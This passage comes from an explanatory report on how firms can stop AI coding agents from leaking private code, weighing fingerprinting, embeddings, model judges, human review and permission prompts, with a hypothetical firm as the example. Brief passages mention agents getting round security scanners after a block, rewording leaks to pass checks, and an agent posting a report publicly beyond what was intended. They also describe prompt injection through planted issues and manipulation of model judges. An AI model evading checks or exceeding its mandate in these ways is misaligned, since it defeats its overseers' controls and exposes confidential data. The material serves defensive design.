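Now the agent drafts a comment saying "we call round(tax * qty) twice". The surrounding words add more hashes, but the same seven groups still occur, and each still has the same smallest number. The comment's fingerprints therefore include 17, 29 and 38, and the program finds the match.

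This explains the method's guarantee. A run of eight characters contains four substrings of length five, which make up exactly one group. If two documents share such a run, they share that group and keep the same number from it. In general, winnowing catches any shared run of at least

*w* + *k* − 1 characters, here 4 + 5 − 1 = 8.

Eight characters is too short in practice, since the word "function" would set off an alarm. In a test on 500,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues used *k* = 50 and *w* = 100, which guarantees a match for any shared run of 149 characters, or about four lines of code. The program kept about 2% of the hashes. At that rate, 500,000 characters of billing code would need about 10,000 fingerprints, few enough to search before every comment.

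MOSS, a service that detects plagiarism in programming assignments, uses winnowing. It stores each fingerprint's file and line number, so it can show a teacher the matching passages. Its operators say nobody has reported a false match caused by two different texts having the same hash. For Acme, that would mean a match nearly always indicates shared text, though the text may not be secret.

### Renamed and restructured code

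Programmers call similar pieces of code clones and sort them into four types. Type 1 clones differ only in spacing, comments and layout. Type 2 clones also differ in names. Type 3 clones have had statements added, deleted or altered, and type 4 clones do the same job with different code.

Winnowing suits the first type and can handle the second. Another approach is to use embeddings. A model turns each piece of code into a long list of numbers, and similar code gets similar lists. A program can then find the private function with the closest list, even when no long run of characters matches.

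Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, compared embeddings, winnowing, and a combination in which embeddings pick 100 candidates and winnowing ranks them. They took fragments of 100,000 pieces of code, randomly replaced some of the names in half the cases, and tried to find each fragment's source. The score is 100 if the true source always ranks first and 50 if it always ranks second.

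| Average length of the fragment | Winnowing | Embeddings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 lines | 20.4 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 3.7 lines | 68.3 | 53.8 | 68.9 |
| 6.5 lines | 84.2 | 81.2 | 89.6 |
| 11 lines | 91.3 | 90.5 | 95.4 |
| 31 lines | 97.8 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

A copied function is therefore easy to trace, unlike a copied line or two. Renaming made little difference. When the chance of replacing each frequent name rose from 10% to 60%, the combined method's average score fell only from 72.6 to 68.6. However, every fragment in the test came from a file in the collection, so the scores don't measure how often these methods would flag code that nobody had copied.

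Restructured code is harder to detect. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete functions from their training data. A coding agent then ran the original and the completion on the same inputs to compare their behavior. In one example, the original function looked up sales commissions for three Bulgarian cities in a table of thresholds and rates. The model's version used a chain of conditions and shared little text with the original, but contained the same rates. Acme's pricing rules could leak in the same way.

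Comparing text at the usual threshold for near-exact copying missed 92% of the functions that one model had reproduced in this sense. The researchers also tested text comparison and embeddings with each set to raise false alarms on 1% of the functions that behaved differently. On one set of Python functions, text comparison caught 26% to 29% of those that behaved the same, and embeddings caught only slightly more, 27% to 30%.

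Running the code is more reliable, but it took the agents two to five minutes per function, depending on the language. It also doesn't work on a comment that describes the code in English.

### Planted marker strings

Acme could also plant a long random string in each private file, perhaps in a code comment, and block any write that contains one. Such a string won't turn up elsewhere by chance, so almost every blocked write would involve real copying. Searching for the strings is fast and requires no index of the code.

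A marker reveals a leak only if the agent copies it along with the code. A marker at the top of each file would reveal a push of the whole repository, but not forty lines quoted from the middle of a file. Putting one in every function would catch more leaks but clutter the code, and an agent might remove the markers while tidying up. No accuracy figures exist for this use.

Decoy credentials, like the ones Dragos planted in prompts, can help reveal a leak after it happens, because whoever finds one may try to use it. Meeus and colleagues suggest future work on "functional canaries", which would mark what code does instead of its text. For example, an invented commission rate for a city that doesn't exist might survive a rewrite that removed every comment.

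### A language model as judge

A model can compare meanings as well as text. Acme could give it a draft comment and the relevant private code, and ask whether the comment reveals anything the public shouldn't know. The detection model in GitLost had no access to the private repository, so it couldn't make this comparison.

In the tests by Meeus and colleagues, the best judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caught 68% of the matching functions at the same 1% false-alarm rate. That is more than twice what text comparison caught, but with a different prompt, the same model caught only 37%.

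The 68% may also be a favourable case. Another judge, Llama 3.3, caught 60% on the same Python functions with its best prompt, but 33% on a second Python collection, 41% on Java and 26% on Rust. The researchers also gave each judge the right pair of functions to compare. Acme would first need a search to find which private function resembled the draft, and its judge couldn't catch a copy of any function the search missed. More recent models may do better.

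Models used as judges can also disagree with each other. Gurioli and colleagues had three models rate similarity from 1 to 5. All three gave the same score for only 44% of the pairs, though their scores were within one point of each other for 83%. A firm that blocks everything rated 4 or above would therefore block different comments depending on the model it chose.

A judge is also the only one of these checks that an attacker can try to manipulate with instructions. If a stranger's issue has steered the agent, the agent's draft can contain such instructions. A fingerprint search hashes them like any other text.

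### What gets past the checks

All these checks depend on recognising the private material, so an attacker will try to disguise it. The Copilot attack in Comment and Control put disguised copies of stolen credentials in a text file. A filter can decode common encodings before it searches, but an attacker can choose an uncommon one. Acme could block any text it can't read, but this would also block some legitimate data files.

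An agent can translate private code without an attacker's involvement. If it rewrites the rounding function from Python to JavaScript so that the function can run on acme/web, the two versions will share few long runs of characters. An embedding or a judge might recognise the logic, but the tests above only compared functions written in the same language.

A fingerprint search can't match words in an image. Software can extract those words, but that would help only partly with the PixelLeak screenshots. The customer records they showed came from a running program's database, so an index of the source code wouldn't contain them.

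Plain descriptions may be the hardest leaks to catch. "Customers will be able to pay in instalments from March" could reveal an unreleased feature without quoting any code. An attacker could learn how to break in from one sentence about where acme/billing fails to check a password. A judge could recognise either as sensitive only if it had been given details of what Acme had already announced and which security holes it had fixed. To catch the unreleased feature, Acme would have to keep a list of its secrets in ordinary language.

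An agent may also respond to a block by looking for a way around it, as the OpenAI model did with a security scanner. If the checking software reports exactly which lines matched, an honest agent can use the report to remove them, but a more persistent one can use it to reword them and get past the check.

### Overlap that isn't a leak

Public and private code at the same firm often share text for good reasons. Both of Acme's repositories might include the same open-source library, licence notice and twenty lines for connecting to a database, and fingerprints would match all of these.

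Meeus and colleagues found that 67% of the functions flagged by text comparison didn't behave like the originals. Many shared only boilerplate (standard code that programmers reuse with little change), descriptions or fragments with them.

MOSS deals with this by fingerprinting the boilerplate separately and discarding any match with it. Acme could do the same with everything already in acme/web and the public libraries it uses. But Acme should review each addition to the exempt code. If the program automatically exempted whatever appears in acme/web, it would ignore later copies of any code that had leaked there undetected.

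Another solution is to ignore any fingerprint that occurs in many files. Gurioli and colleagues dropped those found in more than 0.5% of documents. When they lowered the limit to 0.1%, the combined method's average score fell from 71.8 to 32.5, because so few fingerprints were left to match.

Secret scanners also flag harmless strings that look like keys. *Argus* (2025) reports that on ten popular repositories, TruffleHog raised 370 false alarms and Gitleaks raised 635.

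### 20,000 writes and two leaks

Even a small false-alarm rate causes trouble when leaks are rare. Suppose the agents at a large firm make 20,000 public writes a day and two of them leak private code. A check catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless writes. On an average day it produces:

- 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 true alarms
- 19,998 × 0.01 ≈ 200 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the check would have to flag no more than about one harmless write in 10,000. The 95% detection rate is also optimistic, since the best judge above caught 68% at the same false-alarm rate.

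A model can score well in the laboratory and still have this problem. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a score of 0.985 out of 1 for a model that separates real secrets from harmless strings, tested on 1,500 of each. If the model's errors were split evenly between the two groups, it wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless strings. At that rate it would produce about 300 false alarms a day at the large firm.

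The firm can reduce the share of false alarms by checking only writes from agents that had read private code. Suppose session labels show that only 500 of the day's writes came from such agents, and that both leaks are among them. The same check then raises about five false alarms and two true ones, which a person could review in a few minutes. This works only if the labels are right, because a leak from a session wrongly marked public would skip the check.

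### Where the checks help most

Content checks are best at catching accidental, word-for-word copying, such as the pull request that quotes forty lines of acme/billing. The code is undisguised, and forty lines is far more than winnowing needs to find a match. Acme can also allow a few shared lines and hold only longer matches, which removes many false alarms. The README in GitLost, with its heading and three-word line, would have been too short to match, but a source file leaked by the same route would have been long enough.

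Keys in known formats are the other good case, because people and agents often publish them by accident. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of the commits that Claude Code helped write, compared with 1.5% of all commits, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). GitGuardian sells scanning tools, and the difference may partly reflect what people use Claude Code to build. Blocking a key before publication is much better than finding it afterwards, as Together AI did. A pattern can catch a researcher's token like the one in openai/codex.

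However, the check has to examine every write. Acme could put the check in the job that posts an Agentic Workflows agent's drafts, since the agent has no other way to publish them. On a developer's laptop, an agent can bypass a check in the MCP server by using gh.

### When the index becomes a risk

Fingerprints, embeddings and judges all require Acme to keep a copy of the private code, or something derived from it, wherever it checks the agent's writes. If one index covers every private repository, whoever breaks into it gets material from all of them. An alert that quotes the matching file also shows private code to its reader, who may not have had access to that repository.

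A judge exposes the most because it needs the code itself. Fingerprints reveal much less, but someone can use them to confirm a guess. Suppose someone with the index knows a line of Acme's pricing rules except for the discount. They could hash the line with every plausible discount and see whether any result matches a stored fingerprint. Acme can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash and storing the key separately from the index.

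An outsider may be able to test guesses without stealing the index. If a planted issue gets the agent to post the same pricing line with several different discounts, the check might block only the correct version. The outsider would then learn Acme's discount from which comment is missing. Ending the session after the first blocked write would slow this down, but the outsider could open another issue and try again.

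## Why does human review of pull requests not prevent leakage?

On a public repository, strangers can read a pull request before anyone reviews it. Many firms already have a colleague review each pull request before merging, and that person might notice a leak that labels and text searches miss, but the review only controls what enters the main version of the code.

### The code is public before the review starts

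Take the earlier accident, in which Acme's agent quotes forty lines of acme/billing in a pull request on acme/web. Suppose the agent also copies the function into the website's code. The day might go like this:

| Time | What happens | Can outsiders read the private function? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:55 | The agent commits the function to its own clone of acme/web | No |
| 10:00 | The agent pushes the branch | Yes, in the branch |
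| 10:01 | The agent opens the pull request, and GitHub emails the description to people who follow acme/web | Yes, and followers have a copy |
| 10:05 to 10:10 | Automated scanners start to arrive | Yes |
| 13:55 | A reviewer asks the agent to remove the function | Yes |
| 14:10 | The agent pushes a commit without it | Yes, in the earlier commit and the description |
| 14:20 | The reviewer closes the pull request | Yes, on the closed pull request's page |

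A person could have kept the function private only by stopping the push at 10:00, almost four hours before the review. A wait that long is realistic. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports how long agents' pull requests on open-source projects waited for people who reviewed them repeatedly. The median wait was 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each reviewer's record and 13.5 hours in the later half.

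The scanner times come from two experiments with planted Amazon keys. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* counted 43 uses of a key within an hour of its appearance on GitHub, and estimates that developers have about five minutes before scanners find a new one. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus made 75 private repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. An outsider first used a key after six minutes, and most first visits came at around eight minutes. Truffle Security sells tools for this problem and Codatus was developing one, but anyone could repeat the tests.

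According to GitHub's current documentation, an event can appear in its public activity feed after as little as 30 seconds. Scanners can follow that feed, so Acme can't count on having even five minutes before a scanner detects a public write.

Those scanners were searching for keys. Codatus recorded only uses of its keys, so its test can't show whether anyone read the code beside them. Acme's rounding function might sit on a public page for hours without a competitor noticing it, but the review would not be the reason.

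Rejecting or closing the pull request leaves its page online, and deleting the branch often fails to remove the commits. Opening it as a draft doesn't help either, because GitHub's draft status only marks the work as unfinished for reviewers. A reviewer who comments "isn't this from the billing code?" can make the leak worse, since the comment is also public and shows outsiders which lines to look at.

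### Reviewers look for faults, not origins

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) list goals of code review such as finding defects, improving the code and spreading knowledge through the team, but secrecy isn't among them. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who compared how they review now with how they reviewed before AI-written code, 71% said they now focused more on higher-level matters such as design and intent.

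A reviewer with those priorities would check whether the rounding function belongs on the checkout page and whether it gets the tax right. It probably does, since Acme already uses it for billing, so the reviewer has less reason to object than if the code were new and bad. The reviewer also can't tell from the changed lines that they came from acme/billing.

A reviewer who has worked on acme/billing might recognise the function, but a contractor on the website team might not, and may lack permission to open acme/billing and compare. If the agent is contributing to another organisation's library, the reviewers are outside Acme, so by the time one of them spots Acme's code, an unauthorised person has read it.

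A reviewer can ask the author where the code came from, but the author may not know. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% of respondents said authors failed to explain or justify a change more often than before AI-assisted writing, and 26% said less often. One interviewee described authors who answer, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

### Many public writes never reach a reviewer

Pull request review does not cover issue comments or gists, which can be posted without anyone's approval. In GitLost, the comment went straight onto a public issue. Reviewers can also miss a leak when there is a pull request. In the PixelLeak cases, they saw working pictures in a private pull request and had little reason to check where the files were stored.

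Many pull requests from agents are also merged without a human reviewer. In Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which covers 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026, 44.3% had no human reviewer. The share with one ranged from a third for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, though the sample for each agent must be small. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research with a similar finding, and adds that people who get involved often steer the agent instead of reviewing its code independently.

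### How closely do people read agents' pull requests?

Yu and colleagues followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. They sorted each person's reviews from first to last and compared the first tenth with the last:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the pull request | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
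| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The pull requests did not get smaller over the period. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and all the agents received updates that year. If the code improved, it would be reasonable to approve more of it with fewer comments.

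*Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites some contrary evidence from a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

The volume of review work is less disputed. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% said they encountered pull requests that were too large at least half the time, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Developers who used AI for reviews found it no easier to keep up, perhaps because the busiest people were the ones using it. These are self-reports from one company, and none of the studies measured how often a reviewer notices private code. They suggest that a reviewer would have a lot of other material to check besides Acme's forty lines.

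### Confirmation prompts come at the right time

With a confirmation prompt, the user must approve an agent's action before it runs. If Acme's developer had refused the push at 10:00, the function would have stayed private. Prompts therefore avoid the timing problem. They can also cover gists, comments and new repositories, but they only prevent leaks if users refuse the actions that would cause them.

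According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands are harmless.

In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

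Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their employer's code might be more careful. Still, the drop during a session fits what developers say about themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

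#### "Don't ask again"

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Others have created rules that approve any Python or Node command in advance. Such a rule allows almost anything, since a Python script can push code or create a gist.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) rates "always allow" the worst for long-term security among the common ways to reduce prompts, because each click permanently adds to what the agent can do without asking. For example, a developer at Acme might click "don't ask again" for `git push` while working in acme/billing, which is private. If the setting carries over to acme/web, which is public, the agent can publish code there without a prompt.

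#### What the prompt leaves out

Suppose the developer does read the prompt, and it shows this:

```
gh pr create --repo acme/web --title "Fix tax rounding" --body-file notes.md
```

The command doesn't show that acme/web is public, that notes.md quotes acme/billing, or even that the agent opened acme/billing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same weakness in prompts about files, which show a command but not its effects. Users' approvals contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

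Salerno and colleagues found that people look harder at requests they don't expect. The developer expects a pull request on acme/web because they asked for it.

Clearer wording helps, but reviewers still approve some actions they should block. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data and recipient. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task, but 7 of 34 let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, which nobody had asked it to do.

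Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. Some may have welcomed the extra help, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake. For Acme, a "never" rule for public gists and new public repositories looks safer than a prompt about each one.

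#### Letting a model answer most prompts

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions instead of the user. Anthropic began making this mode the default on several plans in August 2026. The second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Simon Willison accepted that this is better than constantly prompting the user, but pointed out that the model did not block the other 11%.

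Anthropic gives two examples similar to the leaks described here. In one, Claude tried to put a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the other, an agent tried to share a script through a gist. Auto mode blocked the first attempt, and Anthropic says it is designed to block the second. The software now also checks whether the destination of a push or pull request is public before running it.

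In the design Anthropic first described, the second model received the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the contents of the files the agent had read. It could flag that Acme's agent had opened acme/billing and was about to post on acme/web. It also received the text of the comment but could not compare it with the private code. That version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends careful human review when the stakes are high.

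### Ways to put a person before publication

#### Draft in a private repository

Acme could keep a private copy of acme/web, where the agent pushes its branches and colleagues review them. After approval, a person or a narrowly limited program publishes the result. The review is the same as before, but it now happens while only Acme can read the code.

The copy has to be a separate repository, since a fork of a public repository is public too. The publishing step should send only the approved version, as a single new commit, so that private lines deleted during review stay out of the public history.

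Acme would have to keep the two repositories in sync, and outside contributors would no longer see the discussion behind each change. The agent must also have no credential with write access to the public repository.

#### Hold everything that is going out

FINOS's *Git Proxy v2.0* (2026) describes a tool that banks already use to review pushes before they reach outside code hosts. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, names Citi, RBC, NatWest and G-Research among the tool's users. When a developer pushes, Git Proxy runs the firm's checks and sends the commits on to GitHub only after someone approves them. It also records each push.

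Git Proxy handles Git operations but not pull request descriptions or comments, so it would have stopped the copied function in Acme's branch but not the forty lines quoted in the description. FINOS is exploring ways to cover descriptions and comments in version 3. The proxy also can't stop a push that bypasses it. Developers following FINOS's instructions enter a GitHub token when they push, and an agent that can read the same token could contact GitHub directly unless the firm's network prevents it.

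GitHub also has a review queue, but only for pushes it blocks because they contain a secret. Organisations can choose who may override a block (GitHub, 2024). Everyone else has to ask, and a reviewer decides before the commits reach the repository. Acme's pricing rules would never enter this queue, because they don't look like a key. Acme could add an approval step for comments, before the job that posts the drafts written by an Agentic Workflows agent.

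#### Ask a better question

The prompt itself could say who will read the text and which private files the agent has opened:

```
Post this comment on acme/web, issue 412?
Who can read it:      everyone on the internet
Can you take it back: not reliably
Private files read:   acme/billing/tax/rounding.py
[full text of the comment]
```

Software can look up the destination's visibility, as auto mode shows, and session labels could supply the list of files. Salerno and colleagues recommend making consequential actions easier to review and showing whether they are reversible. They also suggest letting reviewers choose between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Acme's developer could then reject this comment but let the agent try again, or tell it not to discuss acme/billing in public at all.

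Nobody has tested a prompt like this on leaks of private code. Yan's results are a reason for caution, because those prompts were clear too.

### Delay and fatigue

The previous section imagined a large firm whose agents make 20,000 public writes a day, two of them leaks. If a person spent one minute on each, the firm would need

20,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 333 hours of reading a day,

which is full-time work for more than forty people. If labels show that only 500 of those writes came from agents that had read private code, the reading takes about eight hours.

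But giving all 500 to one person would recreate the conditions of Anthropic's experiment, with a long run of harmless items and an occasional bad one. Twenty-five people could read twenty each. Better still, the firm could send each text to someone who works on the private files involved, since that person is most likely to recognise the code and judge whether an explanation gives too much away. A content check could highlight the passages that match.

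Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. A firm could also use Anthropic's method and occasionally add a fake leak to the review queue to see whether anyone stops it.

People may review better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading the plans.

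The delay matters more for some writes than for others. A customer who reported a tax error can wait four hours for an explanation. But if an agent has to push to acme/web to run the automated tests on its code, a few attempts would take most of a day, so Acme would want to run those tests on the private copy.

### What a reviewer can do after a leak

Finding the leak after four hours is too late to keep the function private, but it is still much better than never finding it. The reviewer should tell Acme's security staff privately and leave the public thread alone. Acme can then delete the text, ask GitHub to remove the commits, and stop the agent before it repeats the mistake.

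When a whole private repository has become public, Elastic's *GitHub Private Repository Turned Public* advises making it private again immediately and deleting any releases published while it was public. The affected firm should then list the forks and mirrors created during that time and file takedown requests for unauthorised copies.

Removing a leak quickly can help. Outsiders never used the keys in the repositories that Codatus made private again after 60 seconds. When repositories stayed public longer, 38 of the 139 outside uses came after the repository was private again. Most visitors only checked that the key worked. If few people are looking for source code, Acme might remove its pricing rules before anyone who would exploit them sees them, but it could never be sure.

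If the leak contains a key, Acme should revoke it first. People often leave leaked keys active. Truffle Security found and reported over 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, and 80.9% still worked six months later.

Acme could also extend this kind of review to writes that currently get none. Each morning, someone who knows acme/billing could read the previous day's public comments by agents that had opened private files before posting. The reviewer would find some leaks a day late, which is still an improvement on GitLost's case, where no one was due to review the comment.
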